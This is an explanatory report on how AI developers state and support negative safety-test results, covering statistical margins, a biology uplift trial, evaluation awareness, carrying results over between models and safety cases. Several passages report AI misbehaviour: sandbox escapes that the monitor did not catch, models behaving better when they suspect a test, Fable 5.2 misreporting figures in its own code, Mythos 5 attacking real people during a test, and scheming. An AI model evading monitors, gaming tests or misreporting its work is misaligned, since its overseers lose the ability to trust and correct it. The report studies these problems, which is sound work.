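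A monitor may also miss more as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says developers typically have one AI agent watch another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In one experiment, AISI's monitor saw only the actions of models trying to break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

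The 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is still more useful for judging what "no alerts" means once a model has decided to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide.

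### Claiming "no worse than" in medicine

Drug companies often want to show that a new medicine works about as well as an old one, perhaps because the new one is cheaper or easier to take. No trial can prove that two drugs are exactly equal, so before the trial researchers set a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they are willing to accept. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the drugs. If even the unfavourable end of the interval is within the margin, they can claim that any loss of benefit is no larger than the margin.

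An ordinary significance test can't support this claim. Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. He recommends confidence intervals and equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is too small to matter.

Northmoor's registered test for manipulation already has such a margin, set at 15 percentage points above the leaflet in the share of people who change their minds. The table shows two possible results.

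| Volunteers in each group | Changed their minds after talking to Wren 3 | Changed their minds after reading the leaflet | Difference and 95% interval | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 (25%) | 8 (20%) | 5 points (−13 to 23) | *Assessed, inconclusive* |
| 200 | 50 (25%) | 40 (20%) | 5 points (−3 to 13) | *Assessed, below threshold* |

Neither difference is statistically significant. If Northmoor reported only that, readers wouldn't know that the small study's result is compatible with a model well above the threshold, while the large study's result isn't.

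The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, a developer can make its claim easier to support by choosing a generous margin, so it should register the margin before testing. Second, careless work helps the developer by making the two groups look more alike. In an ordinary drug trial, patients who forget their tablets make the new drug look less effective, so the company has a reason to make sure they take them, but in a non-inferiority trial the company hopes to find that the groups are alike. Similarly, if half of Northmoor's volunteers barely talk to Wren 3, the model will look less persuasive than it is. Researchers can check for this by also analysing only the people who followed the plan.

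### What a trial with 153 novices excluded

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work similar to what someone would need to produce a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

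Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The researchers did relax the success criterion for one task after the study ended, but before they learned who was in which group.

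The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

This interval rules out AI having multiplied the completion rate by more than about 2.6, but not a doubling. If a developer's threshold were "triples a novice's chance of success", the trial would support *assessed, below threshold* for the models it tested. The same data would be inconclusive if the threshold were "doubles".

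The trial had less statistical power than planned because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone had put the chance that AI doubles the odds at 20% before the trial, Bayes' rule would lower it only to about 14% after this negative result.

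Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat:

- On growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5% (P = 0.025).
- A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

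The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. But summarizing the study only as "no significant difference" would leave out the evidence that novices got further with AI.

The trial also can't show what newer models or more practised users could do. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A developer releasing a model in late 2026 could copy the design, but could not cite the result as a test of its own model.

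### Tests that are too easy or too hard

In its 2025 report on the model o3, OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, so a reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at finding such mistakes.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) shows that the format may have hidden the improvement. OpenAI had asked the models to pick the single correct answer from several options. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which a model has to identify every correct answer. When SecureBio later used that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have reached its ceiling, so a better model could not score higher.

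Question format also matters when a model is compared with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the virology test, the experts had taken a harder format than the model, so the comparison probably favored the model. A developer that compares a model with experts should give both the same questions, or explain how the difference affects the comparison. In the o3 report, OpenAI clearly explained a similar change to another test, in which it replaced multiple-choice questions with open ones.

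If a test's tasks are so difficult that even a dangerous model would fail them, a score of zero is no evidence that a model is safe. A useful test needs tasks near the threshold for dangerous capability, where models on either side would get clearly different scores.

An evaluator can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR reported that it could not set an upper limit with these tasks. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence, including past trends, information from Anthropic and the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task. The 38 tasks alone would justify only *assessed, inconclusive*. If a developer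 relies on other evidence for a better label, it should describe that evidence separately so that readers don't attribute the conclusion to the test.

### Testing with and without safeguards

Good filters can produce a low score, so *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show what attackers could do if they got past the filters or stole the model, while tests with them show how well the protection works.

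Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four now-outdated models. They didn't have access to versions without safeguards, so they tested the models' chemistry knowledge with questions harmless enough not to trigger the filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
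|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

A reader with only the knowledge results would treat GPT-4o and o1 alike, although o1 refused far more often. The compliance results alone would lead a reader to treat o1 like Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a thief who removed o1's safeguards would get a much more knowledgeable model. The researchers chose the cut-offs of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance only for illustration.

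Anthropic's recent cards give several results both with and without safeguards. The Opus 4.8 card reports that the model did somewhat better than its predecessor on most cyber tests without safeguards, and about the same with them. If Anthropic had published only the results with safeguards, readers would not have known that the underlying model had become more capable.

Developers also need to identify which version they tested, because the default can change from one system card to another. In the Opus 4.8 card, results come from the protected model unless otherwise stated. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic chose between the more and less protected versions according to each test's purpose, and promised to identify the version throughout. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran its test of covert influence campaigns on a variant with reduced safety training. That suits a test of ability,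 since a model trained to refuse such work might score low even if it were capable of it.

A search for weaknesses in the safeguards that finds none is also a negative result. Anthropic reported for both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, meaning a way past the safeguards that would do the most serious kind of damage. How reassuring this is depends on how many people looked, for how long and with what skill. A developer should give those details with the conclusion, just as it would give the number of tasks in a test.

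### Models that suspect they are being tested

The calculations so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use. But a model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, or behave unusually well on a test of its conduct. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares the problem to psychology studies in which people act differently because they know they are being studied. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, warns that the problem undermines the evidence from evaluations and becomes harder to detect as models become more capable.

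Such behaviour makes a test miss a larger share of dangerous models. Suppose a test would catch 95% of them if none recognised it, but half recognise it and behave well. It then catches only 47.5%. In the earlier example with a 20% risk before testing, Bayes' rule gives a risk of 11.6% after a clean result, instead of 1.2%.

Recent models often consider whether they are in a test. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts. According to cheema, suspicion seemed to influence a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5. Unlike the 43%, the 96% can include runs in which the model wondered about a test and then carried on as usual, so it is a poor guide to how many results are wrong.

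Developers can't measure how often a model suspects it is being tested just by reading what it writes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and said so in 11%. The newer model was better at recognising tests, but would have seemed less aware of them to anyone who only read its words.

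An evaluator that can't learn much from its tests has good reason to label the result inconclusive, even if the model behaved well throughout. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research saw so much awareness of being tested in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

#### The reply that awareness changes little

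Developers can reply that a model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if it would behave the same way regardless. Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages this consistency. In the May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic noted some worrying hints of test awareness but said they "appeared to have only modest behavioral effects". The card includes a section on suppressing the model's internal representations of test awareness. Such experiments are sensible because if the model behaves about the same when it no longer seems to recognise the test, its good behaviour probably didn't depend on recognising it. The result still depends on how completely the researchers suppressed the awareness.

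An outside experiment supports the reply for one model and contradicts it for another. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.1 took the shortcut fell from 57% to 53%. For Fable 5.2, it fell from 34% to 7%.

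These figures are tentative, as they come from a couple of days' work on one task and one added sentence. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 behaved well on most of a larger set of tests designed to tempt models, then exploited flaws in an ordinary coding task. In some runs that had looked honest, it had misreported the numbers in its own code. A developer that relied on tests that look like traps would probably overestimate how honestly the model works elsewhere.

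Earlier work found similar effects. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers increased it. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that test awareness has little effect on behavior. Anthropic may well have been right that the effect was small for Opus 4.8, but a developer has to show this again for each model.

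"Only modest effects" is also a "no worse than" claim, so it needs a margin and an interval. A developer could say in advance that it will accept a change of up to five percentage points, then run the same tasks with and without signs of a test. A change of four points would support the claim if the interval were narrow enough to stay within that margin, but Fable 5.2's change of 27 points would not.

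Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often argued, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

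Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. A developer therefore shouldn't use the model's suspicion to dismiss a bad result, though it is a good reason to doubt a reassuring one.

### What a negative result must state

A developer that reports a risk as *assessed, below threshold* should supply the items in the table. Several also appear in STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. The examples come from an invented cyber test of Wren 3, except the group comparison, which uses the manipulation test. If the developer can't give all three of a threshold, an upper limit and some evidence that the test catches dangerous models, it should report the risk as *assessed, inconclusive*.

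| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The threshold and when the developer set it | 20 of 50 tasks, registered before testing began |
| The score and its upper limit | 3 of 50 tasks; the true success rate could be as high as 15%, against a threshold of 40% |
| How far the tasks are independent | 50 attacks on 50 unrelated programs, with one scored attempt at each |
| Refusals and broken runs | No refusals; two runs crashed and staff repeated them |
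| Evidence that people or models with the skill can pass | Two professional security testers, given the same tasks and scoring rules, completed 31 and 36 |
| How often the test misses a dangerous model | It flagged all 12 older models that staff had trained to attack networks, so its miss rate could be as high as 22% |
| For a comparison between groups, the margin and the interval | Margin of 15 percentage points; difference of 5 points, with an interval from −3 to 13 |
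| The version tested and its safeguards | The release version with filters off; a separate row gives results with filters on |
| The effort put into elicitation | Three weeks of work on instructions, with internet access and standard hacking tools |
| Signs that the model suspected a test, and their effect | Signs in 30% of runs; when staff disguised the tasks as customers' work, the score was 4 of 50 instead of 3, a difference of 2 points with an interval from −8 to 12 |
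| What would change the verdict | A score of 20 or more, or evidence that the model was holding back |

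## Relying on tests of a different model

Gathering all of this evidence for every new model is expensive, so developers often argue that a new model is weaker than one they have already assessed and that its risk is therefore no higher. Such a conclusion gets the label *carried over*. It depends on three premises:

- The assessment of the earlier model was sound.
- The new model is no stronger on any ability that matters for the risk.
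- The two models have comparable safeguards, access rules and users.

Claude Haiku 5.5's result on RNA sequences showed that a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at some tasks. Suppose ten abilities matter for a risk, and the new model has a 10% chance of beating the earlier one on each. If those chances are independent, the new model has a 65% chance of being stronger on at least one. But requiring a lower score on every test would be too strict, because scores vary by chance. If the two models were equally able, the new one would score lower on all ten tests only about once in a thousand times. A claim of "no stronger than" therefore needs a margin chosen in advance, as drug companies' "no worse than" claims do.

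A less capable model can lead to more successful attacks if more people have access to it. Suppose an attacker is half as likely to succeed with the new model as with the old one, but the developer offers the new model to the public instead of only to vetted companies, and a thousand times as many people try. The number of successful attacks then rises 500-fold.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU Code of Practice

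The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns the carry-over argument into a formal rule. The European Commission describes this chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Under the rule, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a "safe reference model". The rule applies to one risk at a time, so a model may qualify on biological weapons risk but not on manipulation risk.

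To serve as a reference, a model must meet three conditions:

- It has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has the report. Alternatively, it went on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models.
- The developer has no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable.

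The exception for older models is a weak point because it allows a release date to replace a sound assessment. It should matter less over time, since new models will usually outscore any model released before July 2025.

The developer must not foresee any materially different way the harm could come about with the new model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error, though the developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not know of any difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and must leave a wider safety margin where its measurements are uncertain. These criteria don't mention a wider release or more users, which the Code elsewhere counts as sources of risk, but a catch-all clause about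 "other reasonable grounds" should cover them.

A developer whose model qualifies no longer has to do the following:

- have independent outsiders test the model before release
- give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards
- update its report to the AI Office every six months
- publish a summary of the report

The developer must still justify the comparison to the AI Office, which can then check the argument, but the public may never learn that the developer relied on a comparison. A developer can skip the six-monthly updates only if its model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified. The clause on the public summary doesn't specify whether qualifying for one risk is enough. If it is, Northmoor could qualify on biology and publish nothing about manipulation.

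If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

### What Anthropic tested and carried over for Claude Opus 4.8

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and based much of its risk assessment on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview with expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous help, and with two uplift trials, which measure how much further people get with the model's help. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, explaining that its capabilities did not exceed those of Mythos Preview.

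| Risk | Tested afresh on Opus 4.8 | Carried over from Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Three automated evaluations | Nothing essential; Anthropic applied strong safeguards because the model may reach the threshold |
| Novel biological weapons | Two automated evaluations | The conclusion, which drew on red-teaming and uplift trials |
| Chemical weapons | One test of organic chemistry | The red-teamers' findings |
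| Automating AI research | A capability index from 11 tests instead of the usual 25, and examples of failures from about 5,600 work sessions | The conclusion; Anthropic ran no new staff survey |
| Sabotage by the model | Audits of its behaviour, tests of covert action and monitoring of early use | Most of the analysis of how sabotage could lead to disaster |
| Cyberattacks | Four tests, with and without safeguards | Nothing |

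Most of the new results support the claim that Opus 4.8 is weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 produced a working attack on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine in 8.8% of trials, compared with 70.8% for Mythos Preview. It scored lower than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and scored higher on one.

Anthropic said Mythos Preview fell short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, because its scientific reasoning and strategic judgement were weak. One biology test is directly relevant to that weakness. In it, models predict which altered virus shells will assemble correctly, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Opus 4.8's score fell from 0.798 to 0.746 when it was given extra data that could mislead it, while Mythos Preview's barely changed, from 0.837 to 0.833. Opus 4.8 seems to have the same weakness to a greater degree.

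#### The two higher scores

Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the automated weapons evaluations. In one, the model has to design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven of ten pathogens and Mythos Preview for none. Anthropic believes its grading script wrongly penalised a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. The detailed scores fit that explanation, since Mythos Preview did as well or better on four of the five criteria and much worse on the fifth.

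But if the script was wrong, Mythos Preview has no valid score on this test, so the test can't show that Opus 4.8 is no stronger than Mythos Preview. Regrading the saved answers would settle the question. The consequences are limited because Anthropic doesn't use this test to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and it already protects Opus 4.8 against misuse for known weapons.

The other evaluation involves predicting how well RNA sequences will perform. Opus 4.8's predictions had a correlation of 0.786 with the true values, against 0.768 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic then added a measure covering only the top 5% of sequences, on which Opus 4.8 scored −0.029 and Mythos Preview 0.214. This measure is sensible because a designer would develop only the best candidates. Still, Anthropic appears to have chosen it after seeing the scores, so the reassuring result deserves some suspicion.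 But Anthropic published both figures, and Opus 4.8 also trailed Mythos Preview on the original measure of how good its own designs were.

#### A wider release

Anthropic made Opus 4.8 generally available, unlike Mythos Preview. It therefore considered two more ways sabotage by the model could cause serious harm, by undermining research at other AI companies or decisions inside major governments. Anthropic called its ability to monitor these customers only a weak mitigating factor. It did not expect the model to behave differently when they used it, based partly on "a few very lightweight assessments".

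For these two dangers, Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7, which was already on general release, and judged the gain in ability too small to raise the risk significantly. That may be right, but Opus 4.8 could still pose more risk than either Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, because it is more capable than the first and more widely available than the second.

#### A critic's objection

The critic who disputes the rewording of CB-2 also objects to what they call a decision not to test Opus 4.8. They argue that the comparison works only if Opus 4.8 is no stronger than Mythos Preview on any relevant ability, and cite the two higher scores.

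Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 but left out the new staff survey and the weapons tests that need human participants (expert red-teaming and uplift trials). Separately, it published no new Risk Report. Under Anthropic's policy, a Risk Report covers all its models, and a new model requires a fresh public analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed. Anthropic included an updated analysis in the Opus 4.8 card anyway. The rewording doesn't invalidate the comparison either. If the new wording sets a higher bar, as the critic believes, a model no stronger than one that fell short of the old bar falls short of both.

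The critic is right that the comparison has to hold for every relevant ability, and it looks weakest for chemical weapons. Red-teamers had found that Mythos Preview made errors and reasoned sloppily in ways that would lead to failure. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 is no more capable overall than Mythos Preview, citing its automated biology tests and one organic chemistry test. But a model that knows less could still make fewer of these errors if it is more careful. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 much better than earlier models at admitting flaws in its own code, and nobody checked whether it also makes fewer mistakes in chemistry.

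The critic also cites a test in which attackers tried to hijack a model while it operated a computer. With up to 200 attempts, they succeeded 57% of the time against Opus 4.8 with safeguards on, compared with 21.4% for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had relied on the Mythos Preview result instead of testing Opus 4.8, on the grounds that Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, it would have missed the higher success rate.

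### Claude Sonnet 5 and chains of comparisons

A month later, Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic again ran only automated weapons tests and again said so. It found Sonnet 5 comparable to Opus 4.8 and repeated that model's conclusion on CB-2, which had been repeated from Mythos Preview. A reader looking for the human tests behind the Sonnet 5 conclusion has to go back through two earlier cards.

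"Comparable" is a looser standard than "no stronger". On the test with virus shells, Sonnet 5 scored higher than both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 under most conditions. Small differences can add up when a developer justifies skipping tests on each model by comparing it with the previous one. Suppose a threshold is 40 points and the only fully tested model scored 34. If each of the next three models scores two points more than the one before, each is comparable to its predecessor, but the third has reached the threshold. Samwald and colleagues don't expressly forbid such chains, but they require a reference model to have completed the full assessment, which suggests that the chains shouldn't be allowed. A developer can avoid the problem by comparing each new model directly with the fully tested one.

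Anthropic could also have compared Sonnet 5 with the stronger Mythos 5, as it did for the risk of automating AI research. But it had called its CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. So knowing that Sonnet 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 is not very reassuring.

The Sonnet 5 assessment was careful in other ways. Anthropic ran the automated weapons tests on several versions from training, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. It also published results on AI research tasks that it had stopped reporting for Opus 4.8. The section on chemical weapons was less thorough. Anthropic described its safeguards and said it had done no dedicated red-teaming, but the section didn't compare the model with an earlier one, whereas the Opus 4.8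 section did.

Anthropic also carried over a worrying conclusion from Sonnet 4.6, which it had treated as able to help with known weapons, and gave the more capable Sonnet 5 the same kinds of protection. Carrying over a worrying conclusion needs much less evidence than carrying over a reassuring one, because a mistake would only lead to some unnecessary safeguards.

### What OpenAI and Google have said

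OpenAI has applied test results to a setting that may be stronger than the one it tested. GPT-5 Pro used the same model as GPT-5 Thinking but with more computing in parallel on each answer. OpenAI said that its safety results for GPT-5 Thinking were "strong proxies" and that it had therefore not rerun the tests. OpenAI deserves credit for stating this explicitly. The results may transfer well for behavior such as refusing harmful requests. For dangerous abilities, however, a low score for GPT-5 Thinking doesn't show that GPT-5 Pro would also score low, because extra computing can raise a model's score. Samwald and colleagues list extra computing among the changes that may oblige a developer to update its report.

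New products built on an existing model pose a similar problem. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more time and opportunities to act than a model in an ordinary session, so tests of Astra in ordinary sessions would not be enough to show how safe dots are.

A year earlier, companies had offered much less explanation. Fortune reported in 2025 that OpenAI would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". Readers can't tell from that reason which earlier model OpenAI used for comparison or which tests still applied. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, worried that this would leave out versions that are given extra training for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity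 and can behave very differently from the original.

### When carrying over is reasonable

The strongest argument for carrying over results is that thorough tests use scarce people and time. The biology trial with 153 novices allowed for almost 24,000 hours of laboratory work. No company could repeat that for every release, and trying would leave the same experts less time to design better tests. Anthropic said it did not improve its automated tests on known weapons because it preferred to work on more informative tests for novel ones. Samwald and colleagues also accept that developers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate.

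Drug regulators allow similar borrowing for generics, but require a specific test first. In the United States, a generic must normally contain the same active ingredient as the original, in the same strength and form. Its maker must also show bioequivalence, meaning that the drug reaches the blood at nearly the same rate and in nearly the same amount. Typically, a few dozen healthy volunteers take both products. The maker calculates the ratio between the two products for peak concentration and total exposure, and the 90% confidence interval for each ratio must lie between 80% and 125%. The maker can then rely on the original's trials. Regulators require the comparison to be with a designated reference product, normally the original, so that small differences don't add up from one generic to the next.

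This works for generic drugs because the active ingredient is the same, so blood levels are a good guide to the drug's effects. A new AI model is more like a new drug of the same type, which needs its own trials. Developers also have no single measurement that predicts every dangerous ability. Anthropic's capability index placed Opus 4.8 below Mythos Preview, which was right overall but didn't predict Opus 4.8's higher RNA score. The closest match to a generic is one model sold with two sets of safeguards, like Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Tests of the model's abilities apply to both products, but the safeguards have to be tested separately for each.

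Carrying over an earlier model's test results is most reasonable when the new model is a restricted version of the old one or is clearly weaker on tests closely tied to the risk. Developers should not do this if the earlier verdict was close, or if the new model has more tools, more computing time or many more potential users. Results on a model's conduct also carry over poorly, since a less capable model may be easier to hijack or more willing to misbehave.

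### What a *carried over* entry must state

Suppose Northmoor releases Wren 3 Mini, a smaller version of Wren 3, and wants to reuse Wren 3's cyber test result. The entry for Wren 3 Mini should contain the following.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The model that had the full test | Wren 3, release version with filters off |
| That model's status and result | *Assessed, below threshold*: 3 of 50 tasks, threshold 20 |
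| What staff tested on the new model, and the margin | 100 short security exercises: Mini solved 30 and Wren 3 solved 41, a difference of −11 points with an interval from −24 to 2; staff had set a margin of 5 points in advance |
| Every test on which the new model did better | Finding flaws in old file formats, 6 of 10 against 5; on 200 fresh questions, Mini scored lower |
| Tests that staff did not run, and why | The 50-task attack test, which takes three weeks to prepare |
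| Differences in safeguards, tools, access and users | Same filters and tools; Mini is free to the public and Wren 3 is only for businesses, so staff tested the filters again and revised their estimate of how many people might misuse the model |
| What would end the carry-over | Further training, new tools or more computing time for Mini, or doubts about the Wren 3 result |

A carried-over result can't be stronger than the original. If the Wren 3 test had been inconclusive, the entry for Mini should be marked inconclusive too. If Northmoor has no comparison of the two models on abilities relevant to cyberattacks, the correct label for Mini is *not assessed*.

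## Keeping gaps visible in safety cases and summaries

A developer can mark a risk *not assessed* in the body of a report and still call overall risk low in the summary, without anyone meaning to mislead. Suppose Northmoor's testers honestly record in the status table for Wren 3 that biology and cyberattacks are below threshold, and that manipulation and sabotage are *not assessed*. The person writing the executive summary mentions only the two available results, both good, and the press office shortens this to "Overall risk is low." Spreadsheets can hide gaps in a similar way. The standard averaging function skips empty cells, so two low scores and two blanks give a low average.

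A caveat can also disappear between one report and the next. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 2025, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, had become too easy to be used to rule out danger. A few months later, Anthropic reported that the Claude 4 models were below the threshold on its tests, including LAB-Bench, without repeating the warning.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

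Safety cases came to AI from other industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces their formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case consists of claims, evidence for the claims, and arguments for why the evidence is good enough. The main claim might be that Wren 3 poses no unacceptable risk. The argument would be that Northmoor's framework names four risks and that Wren 3 is safe on each. This creates four smaller claims, for which test scores are the evidence.

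The argument also depends on the list of four risks being complete. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), an example case about cyberattacks, records such an assumption as a "side-claim" next to the argument, where a reader can challenge it. The template covers only part of what a full case would need, so it also marks several claims as out of scope.

Many engineers draw their safety cases as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals, parallelograms contain the reasoning that links them, and circles contain evidence. A small hollow diamond under a goal means the author hasn't yet developed any support for it. A diagram for Wren 3 would have circles below biology and cyberattacks and diamonds below manipulation and sabotage, so readers could see that half of the goals have no support yet. The diamond doesn't show why the support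 is missing, so Northmoor should print the status label beside it.

This only works if authors draw the argument properly. Feakins and colleagues criticise the cyber template for putting evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument in between. Without that argument, readers can't tell what evidence the claim still needs.

Missing tests matter most in inability arguments, which rely almost entirely on negative results to try to show that a model isn't capable of causing serious harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early AI safety cases would rely on these arguments, and that developers would later have to argue that dangerous abilities won't lead to unacceptable harm.

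### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Take the claim that Wren 3 can't break into a well-defended network:

- A customer reports that Wren 3 did break into one. This contradicts the claim itself.
- A fault in the scoring program marked successful attacks as failures. This discredits the evidence.
- The scores are right, but the test networks were much harder to attack than real ones. This breaks the link between the evidence and the claim.

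"Nobody has tested sabotage" is also a defeater, and listing it gives somebody a reason to deal with it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that outsiders help look for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. It suggests ranking defeaters by how likely each is to hold up, how much it would damage the case and how much work it would take to resolve.

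*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for a safety case about AI agents that a company's employees use. One defeater, that continued use may change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways, is marked as open, high in importance, and impossible to resolve with better evidence or arguments. Another, that staff in restricted teams might use agents without anyone noticing, is marked as open and moderate in importance, and monitoring might help. Readers can see which doubts remain and which ones more testing won't remove.

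### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend. According to the case, a model would need both stealth as good as that of the most skilled people and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. DeepMind used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't have both.

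Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case that a model was unable to scheme. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report that the tests moderately support the claim that the model does badly on tasks like the ones DeepMind designed. The tests only weakly support the broader claim the safety case needs, that the model lacks the relevant abilities in real use.

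The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. The update passed the ordinary checks without anyone having to hide anything. This was an accident rather than sabotage, but it undermines DeepMind's premise that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers' second example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss falls short of the $1 billion they use to define severe financial harm.

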